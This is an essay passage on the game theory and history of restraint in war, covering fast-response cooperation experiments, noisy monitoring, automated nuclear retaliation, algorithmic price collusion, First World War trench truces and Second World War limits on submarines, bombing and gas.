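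On this reckoning, faster detection and faster response can only help, because they leave the violator less time to profit.

### Faster answers in the laboratory

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how speed affected cooperation among students in California. The students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 60 seconds, then changed partners. Mutual cooperation paid at a rate of 10 points, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. The other two payoffs varied between games.

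In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and cheating whenever they liked and saw their partner's choice almost at once. In another version, the minute was divided into eight subperiods, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each. In a third, players made a single choice for the whole minute. Once the players had some experience, the median pair cooperated 89 percent of the time in the continuous version, 25 percent with eight subperiods and not at all in the one-shot version. The table breaks down the first two figures by payoff.

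| Payoff for cheating alone | Payoff when both cheat | Cooperation, continuous | Cooperation, eight subperiods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% |

The payoffs mattered enormously when responses were slow, but hardly at all when responses were fast. This is encouraging for limits in war, where nobody can choose how tempting it is to break them.

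Textbook theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games, because everyone knows when they end. Cheating is the better choice in the last moment, so it is also the better choice in the moment before, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the students' behaviour by how little a player can lose by waiting. A player who cooperates until the partner cheats, and then responds, loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best possible timing, where x is the payoff from cheating alone, y is the payoff when both cheat, and τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the minute. With a reaction time of about 0.6 seconds, this loss is tiny. A player who cheats much too early gives up the cooperative payoff for the rest of the game.

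From this reasoning they derived a prediction for the median rate of cooperation:

1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y).

With x = 18, y = 4 and eight subperiods, τ is 1/8 and the formula gives 47 percent, close to the 50 percent in the table. New sessions then used between two and 60 subperiods. Cooperation never developed with two or four subperiods, and it rose almost linearly as the lag shrank, approaching the continuous-time level at one-second intervals.

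Fast responses also made it easier to repair a breach. When a player cheated before the last ten seconds, that player was the first to cooperate again in 82 percent of cases, and the partner was first in another 16 percent. Pairs eventually returned to mutual cooperation 85 percent of the time. A player stuck in mutual cheating risked almost nothing by offering to stop, because he could withdraw the offer within a second if the partner ignored it.

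One player switched to cheating for an instant, then switched back before her partner could react, earning a fraction of a cent. She did this many more times until her partner retaliated. Violations that end before the other side can respond are a problem for any limit that depends on retaliation.

The minute-long games all had a known end, which wars do not. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compared fixed and random endings. Its 240 participants, mostly students in Bologna, could change their action about six times a second. Some games lasted exactly 60 or 20 seconds. Others could end at any moment and lasted 60 or 20 seconds on average.

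In the long games, median cooperation was about the same under a fixed end (84 percent) as under a random one (85 percent). In the short games, it was 79 percent under a fixed end and only 47 percent under a random one. This was surprising, because theory and earlier experiments with separate rounds both suggested that a random end would increase cooperation. Players who don't know which round is the last can't plan to cheat in it.

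Bigoni and colleagues think the explanation is learning. In all versions, players often cheated outright at first and moved towards conditional cooperation as they found that it earned more. When games were short and stopped at random, some ended before the victim could respond, which made cheating look worthwhile. By their estimate, an unconditional cheater facing a conditional cooperator earned 0.48 points a second in the short random games but 0.06 in the long fixed ones, compared with 1 point for steady cooperation. Cheating still earned less than cooperating in the short random games, but players took longer to learn this. An extra version, in which game lengths varied but players knew each one in advance, suggested that unpredictability harmed cooperation more than variation in length did.

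A war that might end any day is more like the short random game. Armies also cannot learn that restraint is to their advantage through a series of practice wars against new opponents. The high cooperation rates in both experiments come from people who played a dozen or more times in all.

### When a side cannot be sure what it saw

Every player in these experiments could see exactly what their partner was doing. An army has to infer what the other side is doing from radar tracks, intercepted messages and damaged buildings, and sometimes it will infer wrongly. One such error is a false alarm, in which the army concludes that the other side has broken a limit when it has not.

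Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm per 1,000 readings. If somebody checks it once a day, a false alarm comes about every 1,000 days, which is longer than most wars last. If software checks it 1,000 times a day, a false alarm comes about once a day, even though the sensor's error rate hasn't changed.

False alarms would make the limit less valuable if each one ended it for good. Under the payoffs above, a limit that both sides always keep is worth 30 points to each, and having no limit is worth 10. With one false alarm in 1,000 days, the limit is still worth 29.8 points. With one a day, it is worth 11.8, so nearly all the benefit is lost even though neither side has cheated.

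The army could reduce false alarms by acting only on two alarms in a row, which would delay its response by less than a minute and a half. If errors are independent, two in a row occur once in a million readings, and at 1,000 readings a day that restores the interval of about 1,000 days between false alarms. But errors in the same sensor are rarely independent. A flock of birds that causes one false reading is probably still there at the next. Suppose half of all false readings are followed by another, while the overall rate stays at one in 1,000. False readings then come in runs that average two, so a run begins about every two days. Half the runs contain at least two false readings, so the army gets a false double alarm about every four days. Adding a second sensor of a different kind would help more than taking a second reading with the same one.

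Another remedy is a milder punishment. Ignoring discounting, a violator in the example gains 2 points for each day before the other side responds and loses 2 for each day of reprisals, so reprisals need last only as long as the violation did. An army that responds within a minute could therefore stop after a minute, and a false alarm would do it very little harm. This is the best argument for fast automated responses, but it depends on the accused side accepting the attack as a reprisal. If the alarm was false, that side has done nothing and sees an unprovoked attack, which it should answer under its own rules.

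Economists studying business partnerships found a deeper problem with speed. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes players care more about the future; shorter periods between decisions; and a shorter wait before players receive the information that has built up. The three are equivalent if players see each other's actions perfectly. If they see only imperfect signs, a lower interest rate still always helps cooperation, but the other two changes always harm it when the interest rate is already small.

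A formula from Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, makes the reason easier to see. They work with a slightly different game, which they describe as essentially equivalent for this purpose. If the players are patient enough, the best average payoff they can sustain is

R − g·p/(q − p),

where g is the gain from cheating, p is the chance in each period that an honest player triggers punishment, and q is the chance that a cheat does. The second term is the cost of punishing the innocent. It is small only when the evidence separates the innocent from the guilty well, and a short period contains little evidence.

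Suppose two armies have the payoffs used above, so that g = 2. Unexplained explosions along the border happen on average once in ten days while both sides keep the limit, and three times in ten days if one side cheats. If the armies review their policy almost continuously, they have to treat each explosion as possible cheating when it happens. Both p and q are tiny, but q is always three times p, so p/(q − p) is one half and the best average payoff is 3 − 1 = 2 points a day.

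Suppose both armies now keep their conduct fixed for 100 days at a time and punish only after a period with 20 or more explosions. A period without violations averages ten explosions and reaches 20 about 0.35 percent of the time. A period with violations averages 30 and reaches 20 about 98 percent of the time. The best average payoff rises to 2.99.

The slow review gives a violator up to 100 days before anybody responds, so it requires a lot of patience, which with these numbers means a discount rate below about 0.007 per day. At 0.1, the rate in the first example, the slow review fails and the continuous one barely works. Whether an army should slow down therefore depends on how long it expects the war, or the rivalry, to last.

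The result also depends on the kind of signal the armies watch. The explosions are bad news that arrives in separate events, and continuous review of such events still supports some cooperation. But suppose the armies watch for good news instead, with each side sending an all-clear from time to time, and fewer when it is cheating. An army that checks every second will almost always find no all-clear, whether or not the other side is honest, so it learns almost nothing from the absence. Fudenberg and Levine find that cooperation then collapses completely as the checks become more frequent.

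Cooperation also collapses under frequent checks when the sign of cheating is a level that fluctuates continuously, like the volume of radio traffic, and cheating only shifts its average. Over a short interval, the random fluctuations are too large for the shift to be noticeable. But if cheating makes the level more erratic, frequent checks can sustain nearly full cooperation. An army would therefore want to know how a violation changes its data before deciding how often to act on them.

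All these punishments hurt both sides. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, found that continuous noisy information can still support incentives if one player compensates the other, which economists call a transfer. Sudden events can support incentives with or without transfers. Enemies at war rarely compensate each other, although one might offer to pay for the damage from a stray bomb. They mostly have to rely on retaliation, which depends on clear events.

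In the theory, the harm comes from tying a decision to each sensor reading, which is the natural way to build an automatic response. An army can avoid this without using worse sensors by reading its instruments 1,000 times a day and deciding once a day on the whole record.

### Retaliation left to a machine

Automatic retaliation still has an appeal because the enemy may believe the threat. A leader who threatens nuclear war but keeps the final decision can always back down, and handing that decision to a machine removes the option. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system known as Dead Hand, which left the last step to a person. Once switched on, if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

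In *Delegating Destruction* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. British respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when it detected the NATO attack.

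Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Twenty percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary threat. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, the effect on belief in the threat held, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

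The researchers then surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, who read both versions. The members were about nine points less willing to cross the line under the automated threat, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases and saw no greater risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or thought an unprecedented machine would give them an easier excuse for backing down.

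The politicians' answers weaken the simple theory that a machine deters because its threat is more believable. Everyone surveyed was also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy that it was on, and the enemy would have reason to suspect a bluff, since few leaders would want to give up control.

In the survey, an aggressor uses the threat to keep what it has taken. The same threat could also protect a limit that both sides want. It looks ideal in the first model because retaliation is certain and the lag is close to zero. But false alarms make it dangerous, because a leader who has committed to retaliate so that he can't lose his nerve also can't hold back when he notices a mistake.

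### Software that learned to keep prices high

Machines already play a repeated game of this sort in markets. Two shops would earn more if both charged high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If they keep prices high without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. It has the same structure as a tacit limit, although it harms customers.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs competing in a simulated market could settle on prices above the competitive level without any communication. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that the programs had only their own record of profits to learn from. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices, and then both returned to high ones. Many readers concluded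 that machines could learn deterrence on their own.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) cast doubt on that reading in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They rebuilt the original simulation and found the same high prices and the same pattern after a price cut. They then froze the programs' strategies to stop further learning and checked whether the punishment made undercutting unprofitable. The punishment deterred only price cuts that a profit-maximising rival would not have chosen anyway. The high prices lasted because neither program tried the profitable price cuts.

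Newer programs do better on this test, but not reliably. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more advanced learning method that can reach collusion within 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, undercutting was profitable, though typically by only hundredths of a percent. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simpler software, which estimates demand from a flawed model and then sets the best price according to that estimate, can end up with high prices and no punishment.

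Two military systems that were like the frozen pricing programs might leave each other's satellites alone in every exercise, and an observer might mistake this for fear of retaliation. The restraint would last only until one of them met an opponent that tried something new. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites evidence from markets that collusion between programs that had trained together broke down when they faced new opponents. Enemies do not train their systems together, and they also lack the time, since 50,000 periods would take 137 years at one decision a day.

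Real markets provide some evidence that the effect exists outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a 2024 study of German petrol stations with a single local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The review also notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. A war, too, may have more than two parties able to break a limit.

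### Deterrence at the next level

In the repeated game, each side holds back for fear that the other will retaliate in kind, as when I spare your ports so that you will spare mine. The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour instead attribute restraint to the fear of a more severe response. Their *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) models a confrontation with two levels of fighting and a line between them that both sides recognise.

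A Challenger first decides whether to demand a change in the status quo. The Defender can give in, respond in kind or escalate across the line. If the Defender responds in kind, the Challenger can stop there, and the conflict stays limited. If the Challenger escalates instead, the Defender must choose between backing down and all-out war. Neither side knows for certain whether the other would rather fight than yield, and the Challenger has to judge the Defender's willingness to fight separately at each level.

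In this model, no limited conflict would happen if each side knew how the other would respond. A Challenger that foresaw an effective response would not mount a challenge, and one that foresaw surrender would mount one and win at once. Limited conflict is most likely when the Challenger wrongly expects the Defender to give in. When the Defender instead responds in kind, the Challenger learns that it is willing to fight at the lower level, infers that it is probably willing to fight at the higher one too, and stops.

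In the article's example, a limited conflict is worth 40 to the Challenger, escalating against a Defender who backs down is worth 45, and all-out war is worth 25 to a Challenger who would rather fight than yield. If q is the chance that the Defender will fight back at the higher level, escalation is worth 45 − 20q, so this Challenger stays within the limit once q exceeds one in four. A Challenger who values all-out war at zero would stay within it once q exceeds one in nine.

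Kilgour and Zagare cite the Korean War as a case. The UN command had not expected China to fight, and when China did, Washington quickly scaled back its aims and Marshall decided to limit the war. The model fits this change of aims well but the sparing of Chinese territory less well, because the American government was already treating a stray attack on a Manchurian airstrip as a mistake weeks before China entered the war.

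The two theories also differ on whether better information makes a limit safer. In the repeated game, the limit is safer the better each side understands the other's intentions. In Kilgour and Zagare's game, a limited war begins with a misjudgement, and the surprise of the Defender's response keeps it limited. If everybody already knew that the Defender would respond at the lower level, the response would reveal little about what it would do at the higher one, and the Challenger would often escalate.

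That last result implies a problem for automated defences, though the article predates them. Suppose a navy announces that its unmanned boats will fire back at anything that fires on them. When they do, the attacker learns that the software works, but it learns less about whether the government would go to war, which is what it needs to know before deciding whether to stop.

The model has gaps, several of which its creators point out. It can show when a limited conflict is possible but not when one will occur, because every equilibrium that allows one exists alongside another that rules it out. It assumes that neither side prefers a limited war to peace, although some governments plainly have. It also ends after a few moves, so it can explain why a war did not widen at a particular moment but explains little about why both sides kept the same limits for the next two years. The repeated game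 better explains how limits last. In Korea, fear of a wider war may have prevented the first escalation, and the daily exposure of ports and airfields to attack may have kept the limits in place afterwards.

### Where war departs from the model

The most dangerous assumption in the repeated game is that the victim can always hit back. Some violations are worth committing because they might destroy the means of retaliation. Let d be the chance that an attack does this, leaving the attacker with 5 points a day for good. The condition for keeping the limit becomes

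(1 − d)·e^(−rL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the original payoffs, even an instant response (L = 0) fails to hold the limit once d is above 50 percent. At r = 0.1 and a lag of two days, the threshold falls to about 39 percent. Speed can also help here if the response is launched before the attack lands, but then the decision to respond depends on a warning that may be false.

The model also gives the armies the same payoffs every day. In a real war, a losing side may expect its situation to get much worse whether or not it keeps the limit, so the threat of retaliation matters less to it. Similarly, the students who cheated in the last three seconds had nothing later to lose. A limit might be weakest towards the end of a war, when one government expects defeat and the other cannot tell that its threats have stopped working.

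The students could restore cooperation after a breach by pressing a key, which is why fast and mild punishment looked so promising. The damage from bombing a port can't be undone so easily, and the deaths give the victims' side a reason to keep fighting that no points table includes. Easy repair is more plausible for some limits than for others. For example, two sides that jam each other's drones for an hour can stop and be roughly where they were before.

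Finally, each army in the model is a single player who sees the violation, weighs the future and decides how to respond. Real armies divide those jobs among people who may not want the same thing. The units that faced each other across the trenches of the First World War came unusually close to the model's conditions, since they met daily and could retaliate within minutes, but their generals had different incentives from the troops.

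## How soldiers kept truces in the trenches and why raids ended them

A few months after the First World War began in August 1914, the armies in the west stopped moving and dug in along about 500 miles of France and Belgium. The same units then faced each other for long periods across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Between the big battles, many of them more or less stopped trying to kill each other. A British staff officer touring the trenches wrote that "these people evidently did not know there was a war on" after he saw German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British took no notice.

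Soldiers called these truces "live and let live". Most of the evidence comes from *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, a 1980 book by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth. He drew on diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, and on a smaller amount of French and German material, so his account of the Germans relies mostly on British sources. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of the book, small-scale fighting took up 90 percent of soldiers' time in combat. In small fights, soldiers often had choices that they did not have in a major battle.

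The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), analyzed Ashworth's material as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between battalions. A battalion had about 1,000 men, half of them in the front line at any time. It held enough of the front for the enemy to hold it responsible for shots from its sector, and it was small enough to control its own men. Axelrod argued that killing enemies now leaves fewer to face if a major battle is ordered in the sector, so a battalion gains by shooting whether or not the other side shoots back, yet both battalions prefer mutual restraint to casualties on both sides. But Allied headquarters counted equal losses as a gain, because it expected Germany to run out of men first.

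### Meals, rain and ration carts

Some of the earliest truces seem to have arisen without anyone proposing them, because both armies ate at the same hours. In November 1914 a British non-commissioned officer noticed that the front was quiet after dark, when parties from the trenches went back to collect rations, and he supposed that the Germans were doing the same. After a couple of quiet nights, the ration parties grew careless and laughed and talked on the way back.

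Bad weather had a similar effect. Heavy rain made serious attacks almost impossible, so the shooting stopped, and sometimes it did not start again when the sky cleared.

Soldiers also made truces openly, by shouting or signalling. In one sector they reserved eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and snipers on both sides did not fire on places marked with flags. The most famous open truce came at Christmas 1914. The historian Simon Jones calls it "utterly atypical" in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce*. It is a poor guide to what followed, because open truces were easy to stamp out. The army court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions.

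Tacit restraint left much less evidence for a court martial. In the summer of 1915 one soldier observed that it would be "child's play" to shell the road behind the German trenches, which must have been crowded with ration wagons and water carts. The British mostly held their fire because the Germans could shell British rations in return. A truce that began this way could spread to more hours of the day or to other kinds of restraint, and battalions copied their neighbours.

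### Keeping a truce going

A battalion that never fired might look weak, so soldiers showed what they could do. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. The artillery would land a few accurate shells where they did no harm.

When one side broke the local rules, the other often retaliated two or three times as heavily. A British officer wrote that his men used rifle grenades, which could kill eight or nine men in a trench, only when the Germans became particularly noisy, because the Germans sent back three for every one.

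If both sides had strictly followed a rule of three for one, one grenade would have brought three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod thinks this usually didn't happen because the side that started the exchange could accept the heavier reply without tripling it again, and because many of the rounds missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each side fires three rounds for every enemy round that hurts somebody, and that a fraction h of all rounds hurt somebody. Each casualty then leads to an average of 3h casualties on the other side, so the exchange dies out if h is below one third. If one round in five hurts somebody, the first casualty leads to an average of 1.5 more in total. If one in two does, each reply causes on average 50% more casualties than the one before, and the exchange grows until somebody decides to stop.

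About every eight days, a battalion in the front line changed places with one resting behind it. This rotation could have ended an unwritten truce, but the departing soldiers explained the local rules to those arriving. Sometimes an experienced soldier only had to tell the newcomers that the Germans would leave them alone if they left the Germans alone.

Truces were harder to keep with the artillery, because gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry and so had less to lose from a breach. The infantry therefore courted the forward observers, the artillerymen who came up to the front. "I hope you are not going to start trouble," they would say to a new one, and the best answer was "Not unless you want." *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) describes a cleverer tactic from Ashworth's book. When German guns shelled British infantry,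 the infantry persuaded their own gunners to shell the German infantry, who would then press the German gunners to stop. This worked better than firing at the German guns, which were hard to reach.

One British officer was having tea when he heard shouting, and found his men and the Germans standing on their parapets. A salvo landed without hurting anyone. Everybody took cover, and the British swore at the Germans until a German climbed back up and shouted that they were very sorry and hoped nobody was hurt. His unit was Saxon, and he blamed "that damned Prussian artillery." Axelrod takes the apology as a sign of moral regret that had grown out of the truce. By apologizing, the German also let the British know that the men opposite had not broken the truce, which gave them a reason not to retaliate.

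Much of the firing had also become a ritual. In one sector the German guns were so regular in their targets, times and number of rounds that a British colonel worked out the system within a day or two. He could then walk toward places under fire, which looked reckless to visiting staff officers, because he knew the shelling would stop before he arrived. A German soldier described a British gun that fired at seven every evening and always hit the same spot. Some of his comrades crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst.

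Such fire signalled peace to the enemy while looking to generals like real fighting. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, the politics scholar Yvonne Chiu points out that units could truthfully report how long they had fired and how much ammunition they had used.

### What a general could verify

The generals on both sides wanted to end the tacit truces. They could enforce an order when they could see whether the men had obeyed it, such as an order for thousands to climb out of their trenches and charge. But in the quiet weeks between battles, they couldn't tell whether soldiers were missing on purpose. One unit faked proof of its patrols by keeping a coil of German barbed wire and sending a piece to headquarters whenever it was asked for evidence.

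By early 1915, British headquarters was pressing for more activity. A memorandum of 5 February, which the forum contributor salesie (2008) copied from a history of British intelligence, called for small local attacks to lift British morale and wear down the Germans. Each attack was to have a definite object and a reasonable chance of success, and commanders were to publicise the good ones so that units would compete. The memorandum does not mention truces, and Axelrod doesn't describe them as the target of the raiding policy either. He thinks the policy's first aim was political, to show the French that the British were doing their share.

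A raid sent between ten and 200 men into the enemy's trench to kill or capture whoever was there. Headquarters could count the prisoners brought back from a successful raid and the casualties suffered in a failed one. The Western Front Association's transcription of *General Sir Douglas Haig's Trench Raid Map* shows how closely it did so. The 1916 map belonged to Haig, the British commander in France, and had typed strips glued to it describing 225 raids by both sides. Many strips record the number of prisoners and their regiment, an estimate of the German dead, and the British losses. One raid near Ypres took 13 prisoners and caused an estimated 80 further German casualties, with four British dead and six wounded.

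The map suggests that Axelrod slightly overstates the case when he writes that there was no effective way to pretend that a raid had taken place. Some strips record only that the raiders found an empty trench, or that they failed because nobody had cut the German wire. A battalion that wanted to stay on good terms with the men opposite could have sent in the same report, at least once or twice. Bigger raids were harder to fake. They were more like miniature battles, according to the Canadian War Museum's *Canada and the First World War*, and the raiders had to coordinate with machine-gunners and artillery, so many people outside the raiding party would have known whether the raid took place.

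The soldiers understood the problem that raids posed. Northcott and Alexandrova retell a short story by a trench fighter, which Ashworth quotes and notes is fiction. In the story, British headquarters wants a prisoner or a corpse and orders a raid. One of the soldiers takes the Germans some money and a stray German dog, hoping that somebody will volunteer to be captured. The Germans refuse, but offer the body of a man who has just died, provided the British bury him decently. Headquarters gets its corpse and everybody is content.

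Real raids damaged a truce in several ways. The battalion no longer decided whether to attack, so its past restraint told the enemy little about what it would do next. The men who had been raided didn't know whether more attacks would follow, and the raiders knew that revenge would come but not when or how. Headquarters could also order the reply and set its size, which removed the limits on retaliation that had let earlier quarrels fade. Survivors felt a duty to avenge their dead friends. And unlike the harmless shell at seven o'clock, a raid couldn't satisfy a general while sparing the enemy.

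*Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026) models this conflict formally. The high command benefits from continued fighting, while the units at the front prefer to cooperate. Local truces can form in the model, but they are fragile.

Ashworth found that tunnelling under enemy trenches also disrupted truces, and that many truces broke down because of friction between front-line troops and others in the same army. Some truces survived the spread of raiding. According to Chiu, soldiers later in the war responded to tighter control with more ritual, aiming high and sending patrols along routes where they would not meet the enemy.

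### Whether the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* that Axelrod chose the wrong game. In his view, soldiers generally gained nothing by shooting at an enemy who held back, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. He wrote in the slides for a 2005 talk, *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science*, that shooting was dangerous whether or not the other side shot, and that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get men to fight. On the political science site Good Authority, he credits Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986. Her review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, quotes Ashworth's remark that aggression and survival were inversely related.

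The explanation for a truce depends on which game is used to model it. In Axelrod's game, soldiers hold their fire because the other side would retaliate. If shooting first would be a bad idea even without retaliation, the truce doesn't depend on that threat, and only an order from above is likely to break it.

Gelman's version fits the riflemen best. A man who fires may draw fire within seconds, so it hardly matters whether we call the shot dangerous in itself or dangerous because of retaliation. It fits the artillery less well, because shelling a ration road put the gunners at little risk. The soldier who explained why the British did not do it said that the Germans would retaliate against British rations. The snipers who shot holes in cottage walls also seem to have thought a threat was worth making.

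Northcott and Alexandrova criticise Axelrod's analysis more broadly. It relied on tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who both follow it never breach a truce, but real breaches were common, and the typical reply was about three times as heavy as the breach. Northcott and Alexandrova also cite Ashworth's estimate that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. The prisoner's dilemma does not explain why one sector had a truce and the next did not. Ashworth explains this largely by the difference between elite and other units, since truces arose overwhelmingly between units that were not elite. Most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased, so raids cannot explain most of the fighting.

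Northcott and Alexandrova have the stronger argument, though a defender could reply that some of this evidence counts only against tit for tat and not against repeated games in general. Endless shooting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a front that is three-quarters violent does not contradict the model. But a theory that fits both the quiet sectors and the violent ones does not explain why a sector was quiet or violent. The trenches are also supposed to be the model's best example. *How Models Fail* (Arnold 2015) finds practically no successful empirical applications of repeated prisoner's dilemma simulations in more than 30 years.

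The history explains the truces without a game-theory model. Soldiers knew that harming the enemy would bring retaliation, and many predicted, before the policy took effect, that frequent raids would make truces impossible. Infantrymen had more reason than gunners to care about retaliation because it fell on them. The account of how raids ended the truces doesn't need the model either, since it rests on what headquarters could and could not verify.

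The trench truces suggest that a truce the generals oppose needs soldiers at the front who can choose to miss, and superiors who cannot check whether they did. An autonomous weapon that fires as programmed and logs every shot would remove both. This is a narrow lesson, inferred from one unusual kind of war. *Crimes of Dispassion* makes the related argument that such weapons help to erode moral restraint. Heller (2023) argues that many criticisms of this kind rest on a false picture of soldiers, who are really frightened, biased and tired, and that autonomous weapons will in time obey the laws of war better than people do. He may be right about the law, but the men in the trenches kept their truces by disobeying orders, and better compliance would not reproduce that. The lesson also doesn't extend to limits that governments want, since a drone ordered to stay south of the Yalu might obey more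 reliably than the pilots of 1950 did.

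## Why limits on submarines, bombing and gas ended differently in the Second World War

In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers kept limits that their generals wanted to break. In September 1939 the British and German governments themselves hoped to avoid three ways of fighting that governments had singled out as inhumane between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Both thought that each had military value, and whether the limits held depended largely on their navies and air forces. By October 1939 German submarines were attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. The limit on bombing cities lasted about a year, and neither country ever used gas against the other.

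The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) argues in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that organisational culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight, explains why some limits lasted and others did not. The size of the stakes cannot explain the difference, because the same two enemies were fighting the same war in each case.

### What the two governments had promised

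The rule on submarines was the most detailed. Diplomats drafted it at Washington in 1922, the naval powers accepted it as international law at London in 1930, and Britain and Germany reaffirmed it in the London Protocol of 1936. A submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. In practice, it had to surface and search the ship, and aircraft or other ships might catch it while it was on the surface.

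The rule on gas, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, was simpler. When the war began, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first, but both still expected gas warfare and prepared for it.

Governments tried hard to negotiate a treaty on bombing but failed. Britain even considered giving up the naval blockade, its most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for limits on air attack. Even without a treaty, Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war not to bomb undefended cities and civilians.

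Hitler's reasons for restraint were practical. Unrestricted submarine warfare had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, finds no moral scruples behind the delay in bombing British cities either. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, had no suitable bases for such an attack until Germany captured the Low Countries and northern France. Hitler also saw terror bombing as a final blow against an already beaten enemy, and above all he hoped Britain would make peace. The British government's objections to bombing civilians were more humanitarian, but it also feared the Luftwaffe would do more damage to London than British bombers could do to Germany.

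### Four explanations of how accidents spread

Legro's article is about inadvertent escalation, which results from acts that nobody meant as escalation. He tested four explanations for why some accidents ended a limit while others made no difference.

The oldest explanation is friction, the Prussian military writer Carl von Clausewitz's term for the way things go wrong at random in the confusion of war. When the United States tried to rescue its hostages in Iran in 1980, for example, one helicopter came down because a crew member had left a flak jacket or a duffel bag over a cooling unit. On this view, accidents and escalation are most likely where operations are complicated, the fighting is intense and nobody has good information.

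In a security dilemma, whatever one side does to make itself safer can make the other less safe. In war this becomes dangerous when a surprise attack gives an advantage, or when a side must use a weapon quickly or lose it. Legro's example is the killing at Wounded Knee in 1890. US soldiers were searching a Sioux village, with both sides gripping their rifles, when one rifle went off by accident and everyone started shooting.

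Traditional organisation theory, as Legro calls it, assumes that armed services are much alike. They want independence and a large budget, they prefer to attack, and they follow their routines even when the timing is bad. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for instance, a routine American spy flight went ahead and strayed over the Soviet Union. The theory predicts escalation wherever a service has a routine for using the weapon.

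Legro's own explanation starts from the fact that two services with the same structure can believe different things. Each service promotes officers who share its dominant belief, and directs money and intelligence work to the kind of fighting they favour. The belief affects which accidents happen, and has even more effect on how the service responds to them. A service that favours a weapon will treat an enemy's accident as deliberate and point out the advantages of replying in kind. One that dislikes the weapon will accept an innocent explanation on thin evidence, keep quiet about facts that might inflame people, and stop anyone from using the incident as propaganda.

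### The Athenia and the Bremen

On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 found the British passenger liner Athenia about 250 miles north-west of Ireland. The submarine's captain, Lemp, fired two torpedoes, and 112 people died.

Lemp claimed he took the ship for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, it was doing neither. The evening was clear, and the submarine had come within about 800 yards, close enough to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Lemp was in no danger that would have forced him to shoot first. The U-boats had also sailed with clear orders to obey the submarine rules, and headquarters had repeated those orders by radio that day.

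Legro blames the captain's training. Germany's enthusiastic submarine service attracted some of the navy's most ambitious officers, and its commander, Karl Dönitz, taught them to be aggressive and never to miss a chance. Their doctrine was to attack enemy trade. The crews had practiced sparing ships so little that they needed written instructions on how to do it just before the war. When news of the sinking reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure that no German submarine could have done it, but Dönitz thought that one of his captains very well might have.

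Britain called the attack deliberate and introduced defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the protocol. German submariners then cited these measures as a reason to lift the restrictions on submarines. A German naval staff document dated 22 September shows that some officers were willing to help loosen the restrictions. It suggested giving "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in waters where only British vessels sailed, provided the captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz and another officer later testified that the staff never forwarded the proposal, but one of Dönitz's biographers says that silent approval was official policy.

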